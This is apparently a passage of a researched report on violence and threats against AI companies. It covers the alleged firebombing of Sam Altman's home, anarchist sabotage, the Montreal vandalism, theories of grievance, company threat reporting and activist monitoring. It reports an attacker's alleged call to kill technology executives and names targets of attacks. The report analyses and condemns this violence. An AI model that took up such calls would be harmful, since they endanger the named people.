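If the document is authentic, the attacker's central motive was fear of extinction, which distinguishes this attack from all the European sabotage. The document would also be strong evidence that the attacker wanted to kill Altman and hoped for imitators. Lubrano writes that Moreno-Gama had earlier called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is charged with murdering the head of an American health insurer in 2024.

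His posts on the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, were milder. *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that he had joined the forum about two years before the attack. PauseAI said he had no role in the group. He had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". Stop AI had been able to warn the police about its former associate because its members knew him and saw him change, whereas PauseAI had little more than these messages to go on.

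### The charges

California prosecutors brought eight charges, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. They include attempted arson, possession of an incendiary device, attempted criminal threats and two counts of attempted murder concerning Altman and a security guard at his home. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison.

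Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. American law counts a Molotov cocktail as a firearm for this purpose.

Neither set of charges is for terrorism. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that the federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, was treating the attack as domestic terrorism. In his own office's statement, however, Missakian said only that he would do so if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted to change public policy or to coerce officials. Moreno-Gama allegedly demanded in writing that companies stop building AI, which might or might not meet that test.

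### The defence

At the first state hearing, on 14 April, the public defender Diamond Ward said that Moreno-Gama was autistic and had been in an acute mental-health crisis. She called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exaggerating it to please a billionaire. Moreno-Gama's parents said that he had recently become ill, they had been trying to get him treatment, and he had never been arrested before. The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. An order forbids him to approach or contact Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is released.

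The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, rejected this account, saying there was no evidence of mental illness and that the defendant had understood what he believed his mission to be. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and the judge granted Ward's request for a mental-health evaluation, the Associated Press reported. Ward said the defendant had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI.

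Ward also asked for his release without bail, or for bail of only $10,000, but he stayed in jail. She told the court that he had suffered from psychosis, had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, and had more than one diagnosis, Courthouse News reported.

On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Diversion allows a Californian judge to suspend a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment, and to dismiss the charges if the treatment succeeds. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No verdict in either case is publicly known.

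The diagnosis makes Jenkins's claim that there was no evidence of illness look wrong. It doesn't establish that the defendant did not intend to kill anyone, since a person in a psychotic state can still form a plan and mean to carry it out. Ward's description of the case as vandalism is hard to reconcile with the document and with what the guards say they heard. The prosecution's case also has a gap, because officials had not said by early May whether Altman was at home. A person can be guilty of attempting to kill someone who is elsewhere, but Altman's absence would make it harder to judge how close the attack came to causing a death.

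### A possible accomplice

San Francisco police have considered whether Moreno-Gama had help. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. He checked back in the next day, and the firebombing took place on 10 April.

The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because a friend or relative could have made it without knowing why he was in the city. If she did help plan the attack, he would not be a lone actor in the narrow sense, and the police would have to investigate whether a larger group existed. No charge against her is publicly known.

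### Threats against staff

By July, the Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) was reporting that violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to real security incidents. The threats extended well beyond OpenAI. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama named people at several companies, who had to take it seriously even though he was in jail, because it contained a call for others to act.

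Threats can also be hard to interpret. In November 2026, a South Korean man frustrated with the answers he was getting from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, told it he would blow up the company's headquarters in California. Police raided his home (AFP, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, 2026), but he was apparently joking.

He made the threat to a machine, in a moment of irritation, from across the Pacific. His case is very different from that of a man who travels to San Francisco with kerosene. The police still had reason to check, since some attackers do announce their plans. But a count that treated the two cases as equal would be almost useless for measuring the danger to Anthropic's staff.

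### Broken windows in Montreal

In mid-September 2026 about ten people attacked the Montreal building of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. They smashed windows and sprayed slogans on the walls, including "burn the data centers". Vandals also damaged a nearby building used by an AI company. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions.

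Wilkins's headline says protesters "ransacked" the laboratory, which suggests they went through the offices and wrecked them. The police described only broken windows and graffiti. No injuries were reported, and nothing suggests that the institute lost equipment or research.

Mila was also an odd target for people who fear advanced AI, because it is an academic institute whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists warning that AI could escape human control. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The vandals may not have known this, or they may have objected to AI research of any kind.

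The attack was one of the mildest incidents, but it involved more people than the others in North America. If ten people did plan it together, they were more like the crowds that broke frames in Nottinghamshire than like a lone actor.

### Incidents that probably do not belong

Some events look like attacks on AI because of where they happened or who was involved. Shortly after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's home in a separate incident. Police first suspected negligent discharge, or careless firing, and nobody has established a connection with AI. Counting the incident would record two attacks on Altman in one month, when the evidence supports only one.

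Crowds have also burned driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. One burned in San Francisco's Chinatown during the Lunar New Year celebrations of 2024, and at least five burned in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests over immigration raids. Some protesters distrusted the cars' cameras, but an angry crowd may burn any empty car in its path, so these fires were not necessarily attacks on AI.

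American prosecutors have linked several killings between 2022 and 2025 to the "Zizians", a small group that grew out of Californian circles preoccupied with AI risk. The victims included a landlord and a border guard. None is known to have been targeted for working on AI, so the killings are weak evidence about the danger to AI companies.

### Gaps in the record

No complete database of such attacks exists, so nobody knows how many there have been. Investigators may never connect an unclaimed fire at a building site with AI, and companies seldom publish the threats they receive.

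The apparent increase in threats is particularly uncertain, because people report more of them when the subject is in the news. After the firebombing, companies had good reason to report messages that they would once have deleted. If AI companies received 200 threatening messages in both 2024 and 2026, but reported a tenth of them in the first year and half in the second, the official number would rise from 20 to 100 with no increase in actual threats. Physical attacks are harder to overlook, so the cluster in April 2026 is better evidence of a real increase, but it consists of only a few incidents in three countries.

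None of the attacks listed below is known to have killed anyone at an AI company or delayed the training of a leading model. "No known conviction" means that no conviction was publicly known as of early December 2026.

| Date | Target | Alleged motive | Harm | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2020 | Phone masts in Britain | Belief that 5G caused or spread Covid-19 | About 77 suspected arsons; engineers abused | Few convictions; one man jailed for three years |
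| April 2021 | Amazon data centre in Virginia (plot) | Hostility to the US government | None | Guilty plea; ten years in prison |
| March 2024 | Power supply of Tesla's factory at Grünheide | Environmental damage, treatment of workers | Production stopped for days; losses of several hundred million euros | Claimed by the Vulkangruppe; no known conviction |
| September 2025 | Power supply of the Adlershof technology park, Berlin | Technology's role in policing and state power | Tens of thousands of homes without power for days | Claimed by anarchists; no known conviction |
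| November 2025 | Equinix building site at Meudon | AI in surveillance, border control and war | Fire damage of unknown cost | Claimed by an anarchist cell; no known conviction |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's offices in San Francisco (threat) | Opposition to advanced AI | Staff confined to the offices; nobody hurt | No known charge over the threat |
| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | Fossil fuels and AI's demand for electricity | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power | Claimed by the Vulkangruppe; no known conviction |
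| 6 April 2026 | Home of Ron Gibson, Indianapolis | Opposition to a data centre, according to a note | 13 rounds fired; no reported injuries | No known conviction |
| 7 April 2026 | University building site in Pisa; power installations near Bourges | Links between technology, research and war | Damage of unknown cost | Claimed by anarchist cells; no known conviction |
| 10 April 2026 | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Fear of extinction by AI; the defence cites psychosis | Burned gate; nobody hurt | State and federal charges; not-guilty plea in state court; no known verdict |
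| September 2026 | Mila and a nearby AI company, Montreal | Opposition to AI and data centres | Broken windows and graffiti | One woman questioned and released |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's headquarters (threat) | Frustration with a chatbot; apparently a joke | None | Police raid in South Korea; outcome unknown |

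## How the attacks on AI were explained and answered

The people who attacked AI companies and their suppliers gave different reasons. European anarchists objected to surveillance and war, someone in Indianapolis apparently objected to a data centre, and the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home seems to have feared human extinction. Researchers have looked for a common cause, while companies and their critics have argued over who provoked the violence and how to respond.

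### Three kinds of grievance

Lubrano finds some coordination among the attackers but no single international campaign. He mostly sees separate cells and individuals attacking similar targets. His book *Stop the Machines* divides their grievances into three kinds. Material grievances concern lost jobs, exploitation and inequality. Ontological grievances concern people's sense of who they are, and include alienation and a feeling that machines have taken control of their lives. Existential grievances come from a belief that technology threatens the survival of humanity or nature.

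The Yorkshire croppers had a material grievance against the shearing frame. Kaczynski's complaint that industrial life leaves people without satisfying goals was mainly ontological. The document attributed to Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, expresses an existential grievance. Many attackers combine these kinds of grievance, as the Vulkangruppe did when it accused Tesla of exploiting workers and destroying the environment.

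Lubrano thinks extremists choose their targets for two purposes. They attack prominent people to set an example, which anarchists have long called "propaganda of the deed", and they sabotage infrastructure to hasten the collapse of industrial civilisation. He thinks this combination tends to escalate, since an attack on a famous person can inspire imitators. In May 2026 he predicted that low-level sabotage would continue and that more high-profile attacks might follow. By early December no second attempt on the life of an AI executive had come to light, but seven months is a short time in which to test his prediction.

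The framework fits the European arsonists better than Moreno-Gama. Anti-technology extremists want to destroy technology as a system, whereas someone who fears extinction by AI may have no objection to cars, vaccines or power stations. Lubrano accepts that the attacks on Altman and on the Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson may have come from people with no ties to an ideology or network. But if "anti-technology extremist" covers anyone who attacks over any technology, the term no longer explains much about their motives.

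### Harm with no identifiable author

The April 2026 article in *CTC Sentinel*, which builds on Lubrano's book, offers an explanation specific to AI. It argues that AI often creates an "accountability gap" by spreading a harmful decision over so many people that nobody clearly made it. For example, a clerk may lose a job to new software although no manager set out to get rid of that clerk. An algorithm may reject a claim for benefits because of choices made months earlier by programmers who knew nothing about the claimant.

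The argument then draws on older research on political violence, which suggests that discontented people are more likely to act when they can name somebody responsible. People who cannot tell who is responsible for a harm may therefore target whoever or whatever is visible, such as a well-known executive, a local politician or a data centre. AI's rapid spread adds to the danger. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, but courts, regulators and welfare systems take years to adapt, so people who are hurt in the meantime may have nowhere to complain.

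The attacks so far do not fit this account well, although it plausibly explains how anger could build up. If it were the main cause, some of the attackers should have been people hurt by an automated decision, but none of those who explained themselves complained of losing a job or a benefit to a machine. The closest case in the article is an April 2026 warehouse fire in Ontario, California, that caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Prosecutors accuse a worker there of starting it, but he allegedly complained about low pay and did not mention AI.

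Altman runs OpenAI and Gibson had publicly backed the data centre, so neither was a substitute for an untraceable decision-maker. Fear of extinction fits this explanation even less well, because the harm has not happened yet. The article therefore treats it as a separate grievance, which depends on whether people believe the warning and whether they think the disaster can be prevented lawfully.

### Millions of critics and a handful of attackers

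The worries that the *CTC Sentinel* article describes are far too common to explain, by themselves, something as rare as these attacks.

The article replies that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient, and it relies on psychologists to explain why few aggrieved people turn violent. Fathali Moghaddam compared the path to terrorism to a staircase, with a great many people on the ground floor who feel unfairly treated and fewer on each floor above. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguished radical opinions from radical action, because most people who hold extreme views never act on them.

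This answers the logical objection but gives the police little to use. The article suggests looking for places and groups where grievances are concentrated, and cites an NBC poll from March 2026. Among respondents aged 18 to 34, unfavourable views of AI led favourable ones by 44 percentage points. Among men over 50, favourable views led by two points. Moreno-Gama was 20, so he belongs to the more hostile group, but so do tens of millions of other Americans.

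The article describes itself as theoretical. It does not test any hypothesis against a representative set of cases or claim to predict when or how often violence will occur. A proper test might resemble Caprettini and Voth's study of the Swing riots, which compared parishes with and without threshing machines. Researchers could compare towns where AI had displaced many workers with otherwise similar towns where it had displaced few. There have been too few attacks for such a comparison to show anything yet.

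### Were lawful channels closed?

According to the *CTC Sentinel* article, the most consistent precondition for violence is a belief that lawful ways to get redress are closed. It argues that people have some reason to believe this about AI, and cites the journalist Brian Merchant on OpenAI's lobbying for a ten-year halt to state AI laws. But the outcome of that campaign also shows that the industry's power is limited, since the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the proposed halt from a budget bill.

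Ordinary politics has worked best for opponents of data centres, who had already blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of projects in 2025. The availability of political channels did not prevent somebody from shooting at Gibson's home over a data centre. The attacker may have cared only about the project that Gibson had just supported, or may not have known how often opponents won elsewhere.

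People who want to stop advanced AI altogether have achieved less. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, and two other members had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. None had become law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted the companies' own leaders on the dangers.

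A person who expects extinction within a few years could reasonably find these efforts too slow, but peaceful routes remain open, and violence would not bring a worldwide agreement any sooner. Several of the efforts began after April, so they do not show how the situation looked to Moreno-Gama when he allegedly travelled to San Francisco. But he had been posting on PauseAI's forum for about two years by then, so he knew that a peaceful campaign existed.

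### Whose words are to blame?

After the attack on Altman's home, some commentators blamed people who warn that AI could kill everyone. The charge is hard to dismiss because the document attributed to Moreno-Gama has a part on "our impending extinction". The *CTC Sentinel* article compares such warnings to the academic books that influenced Kaczynski. Those books were fairly obscure, whereas warnings about AI appear in Senate testimony and in statements by the heads of AI companies. A reader can move from these warnings to violence without distorting them, by adding only the belief that politics has failed and that he must act himself.

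The same comparison can count against the companies. Altman said in 2025 that some categories of job would be "totally, totally gone". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs in fields such as law and finance within five years. The companies are spending enormous sums to bring about the upheaval they tell the public to expect, so they should expect some people to be frightened.

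Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported a *Financial Times* count of words about risk, regulation or restrictions. In 2026, Anthropic and Amodei used such words 5 times per 1,000 words, and OpenAI and Altman used them 0.6 times. If a company's own warnings attracted attackers, Anthropic should have been the more obvious target, but the firebomb hit the home of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. One attack is very weak evidence, though, and Altman was already the most famous person in the industry.

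In August Amodei defended his company's approach in a post on X, which *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) called rare. Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but did not think that leaders' warnings were the main cause. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It is probably right about the public as a whole, since people can dislike AI because of their jobs or electricity bills without having heard about extinction, but it leaves open what might move one unusual person to violence.

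In a blog post on the day of the attack, Altman accepted that anxiety about AI was justified and asked people to tone down their rhetoric. He also linked the danger to a critical magazine article about him, which he called "incendiary", but soon afterwards said he regretted the word. His first reaction is understandable, since his home had just been firebombed. But he was right to withdraw the remark, because a magazine that investigates the head of a powerful company is doing its job.

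PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack, and Eliezer Yudkowsky again rejected private violence. People who share his fears argue that they cannot keep quiet about a danger to everyone just because one listener might respond with a crime. This seems right if the warning is at least fairly likely to be true. The burning of phone masts in 2020 did not mean that doctors should have said less about Covid-19. Silence would also weaken lawful opposition such as the November lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs use the companies' warnings as evidence.

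The right to warn people about AI does not excuse every way of doing it. A speaker can say that AI may cause human extinction without saying that politics is hopeless or that a particular engineer is a murderer. Those claims give listeners a reason to give up on lawful action and a person to attack, which the warning alone does not. Campaign groups can also notice signs of trouble that nobody else would see. In November 2025, Stop AI warned the police and OpenAI about its own former associate, which it could not have done if he had had no contact with the group.

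### Does violence help a cause?

An attacker who wants to stop AI also has to believe that violence works. Max Abrahms, a political scientist, tested this belief in 2006 on 28 groups that the US government had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. He found that they had achieved three of their 42 policy goals, or about 7 per cent. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed. Abrahms suggested that people judge a group's aims by its methods, so when a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society and sees no point in making concessions.

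The political scientist Robert Pape had reached a more worrying result in 2003, linking six of 11 completed suicide bombing campaigns to significant concessions. The two researchers chose different cases and judged success differently. Most of the groups they studied were fighting over territory or control of a state, so neither result shows how likely an attack on a company is to succeed.

The size of the demand probably matters a good deal. ETA wanted one power station stopped, and the activists against Huntingdon Life Sciences often only wanted a bank to drop the company as a customer. An attacker who wants every country to halt advanced AI is asking for far more than any victim could grant.

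Violence might still help a movement by changing how the public sees its peaceful campaigners. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this radical flank effect in two online experiments, published in 2022, with nearly 2,800 participants. People read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement, either animal rights or climate. When the radical group used extreme tactics, such as property destruction or violence, participants supported the moderate group more, apparently because it looked reasonable by comparison. A radical group with extreme demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

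Participants in these experiments had just read a description that clearly separated the two groups, but the public may not keep them apart. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza were already running a survey when riots broke out in Barcelona in May 2014. Support for the 15-M protest movement, which had campaigned against austerity, fell by about 12 percentage points after the riots. Other experiments by Feinberg and Willer found that extreme protests usually reduce support for the movement that carries them out. PauseAI could conceivably gain from a contrast with a firebomber, but it had to spend April explaining that he had no role in the group.

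No known poll compares support for AI regulation before and after the attack on Altman's home, so the attack's effect on public opinion is uncertain. In December 2024, a week after the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson was killed, an Emerson College poll found that 41 per cent of voters under 30 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable. Among all voters, 17 per cent held that view and 68 per cent called the killing unacceptable. An attack on an unpopular executive can therefore draw sympathy from many young people even when most of the public is repelled. Many of those who called the killing acceptable would never consider doing such a thing themselves.

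### Bodyguards and police reports

Companies reacted first by protecting their leaders. *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* (Dunham, 2026) reported that by June 2026 personal protection was fast becoming a standard part of executives' pay packages. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, executives were also reconsidering how they talked about their products in public. That could make their statements less provocative, but it would be bad if it also made them less candid about the risks.

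Guards often have to judge an ambiguous threat in seconds. On 15 April, five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn somebody, according to records that the *Wall Street Journal* viewed. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. He may have been threatening the executive, warning of a real threat or suffering from a delusion.

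AI companies also learn of threats from what people type into their products, which few earlier targets could do. The police then depend on the company to decide what to report. Mother Jones (2026) described a case in which OpenAI's staff debated whether to tell the police about an 18-year-old ChatGPT user, Jesse Van Rootselaar. Its leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The murders had nothing to do with hostility to AI, but the case shows how badly a decision not to report a user can turn out.

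Companies may now be reporting users too readily. According to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026), Anthropic reported a Florida woman in October for allegedly telling Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home. The San Francisco Focal, in *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), also counted at least nine police reports the company made in 2026 about threats to its own staff and offices. Five were about conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave the police information identifying the users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible.

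One user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that Anthropic told the police the user was going to kill everyone at the company, but would not give them the messages, citing its own policy. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police did not arrest him. A company has good reasons to protect its users' conversations, but if it reports someone for what he wrote and withholds the messages, the police have to judge him by the company's summary. It would be fairer to hand over the relevant messages or not to name him.

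Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, because a company that stays silent could face heavy liability if a crime follows. He also predicted that AI companies would feel more pressure to "over-disclose" as they became more hated, Common Dreams reported. If a report prevents a murder, nobody can sue the company over it, and if a report leads police to question a harmless user about a joke, few people will hear of it. A company that wants to avoid blame will therefore report too much.

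### Monitoring activists

Anthropic has described parts of its security work in job advertisements. *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* lists the dangers the successful applicant would track, including terrorism, crime, "activism", threats from employees and attacks by foreign states. A separate team assesses individuals and groups who might harm Anthropic's staff. *Protective Intelligence Analyst* says this work includes watching social media and hidden internet forums, and looking for signs that a "person of concern" is moving towards violence.

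Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, wrote in *The American Prospect* in September 2026 that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He drew on another of the company's advertisements and on a podcast in which two of its security managers discussed their work. One of them, Keon Ellison, recalled an executive's trip to a city where protesters had moved their demonstration earlier. A monitoring service gave Anthropic about an hour's warning, and its staff took the executive into the hotel by a service entrance.

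Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's questions, but it had told the *Wall Street Journal* in July that it tracked "concerning behavior over time" to notice escalation early. Some of the people it reported to the police were already on its list. Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, after the science-fiction idea of arresting people before they commit crimes. The managers used a less sinister phrase, "predictive and preventative" security, and Anthropic cannot arrest anyone. Merchant mocked the company for developing a surveillance system that helps its executives avoid the public.

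The hotel story is a poor example of surveillance, since the protest went ahead and the executive only used another door. Any company that sends a well-known person to an unfamiliar city will want to know about large crowds. The advertisement is more troubling because it lists activism with terrorism. Activists are exercising a legal right, and the advertisement does not say how to distinguish a protest that might block a street from a person who might hurt someone. A company could track the time and place of demonstrations and keep files only on people who have made threats.

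Even a very accurate screening method would flag mostly harmless people. Suppose 200 million people dislike AI and five of them will become attackers. A method that detects all five and wrongly flags only one harmless person in a thousand would flag about 200,000 harmless people, or 40,000 for each attacker. Starting with people who have made a specific threat avoids most of this problem because there are far fewer of them, but it would miss an attacker who never announced a plan.

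In September the security guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike over pay, which their union said was as low as $22 an hour. Anthropic advised its employees to work from home, Boguslaw reported, so the lawful dispute kept more of them away from the office than any known threat had.

### Protecting one target and exposing another

Guarding executives more closely may lead attackers to choose less protected targets, an effect called target substitution. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found evidence of this in a 1993 study of international terrorism. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Stronger defences at American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations of officials outside them increased.

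The *CTC Sentinel* article predicts the same for AI, with violence shifting from heavily guarded executives to other people the public associates with the technology. The attacks so far neither confirm nor refute this. The shooting at Gibson's home came four days before the attack on Altman's, so its perpetrator was not reacting to the extra security that followed. Kaczynski's bombs often hit whoever opened the parcel, and attackers like him may not compare targets carefully.

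Protecting one target rarely shifts all of the risk to others, so protection is still worthwhile. But a company that guards only its most famous people may pass some of the risk to employees and local officials who never agreed to bear it. Threat reporting has an advantage because someone the police stop before an attack cannot simply pick another victim. Making sites less dependent on a single power line also helps, since a saboteur who can cause only a brief interruption has less reason to try.

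### Critics and extremists

Lubrano warns governments against treating everyone who opposes a technology as a possible terrorist. Many critics want regulation, privacy or a cleaner environment, and some want to dismantle the whole technological system by peaceful means. Police who treat them all alike will seem to confirm the extremists' claim that technology exists to control people. He criticises the Trump administration's counterterrorism strategy for making far-left terrorism a top priority, partly because violence against technology also comes from the far right and from people with no clear ideology.

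Boguslaw raises a related worry about proposals to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that water and electricity supplies already have. AI companies would get more intelligence from federal agencies, and he fears they could influence whom those agencies regard as a threat. The agencies might then see a campaign against a data centre as a campaign against national security. The status would also have benefits, since a long failure of a large data centre could interrupt banking and other services. Congress could provide the protection and state in the same law that peaceful opposition is not grounds for surveillance.

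The *CTC Sentinel* article goes further and calls better regulation a form of counterterrorism, because fewer people would be left with a grievance and nobody to complain to if they could appeal against an automated decision to a named official. It cites the sociologist Dieter Rucht, who compared anti-nuclear movements and found that governments which negotiated early avoided the worst escalation. France did the opposite in July 1977, when police broke up a march against the Superphénix reactor, killing one protester and injuring about a hundred. Less than five years later, Chaïm Nissim carried out the rocket attack on the reactor, for which he eventually admitted responsibility.

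Rucht's comparison cannot prove that negotiation prevents violence, because governments may find it easiest to negotiate with movements that are already peaceful. At Lemóniz, ETA murdered Ángel Pascual after the Spanish and Basque governments had reached a compromise. Regulation is worth having because it protects the public's safety and rights, and any reduction in violence would be an added benefit. After an attack, governments should continue with the rules they had already planned and prosecute the attacker in the ordinary way, so that they do not appear to reward the violence. British police did much to end the violence against animal laboratories by arresting about 30 activists, while the far more numerous opponents of animal experiments remained free to campaign.
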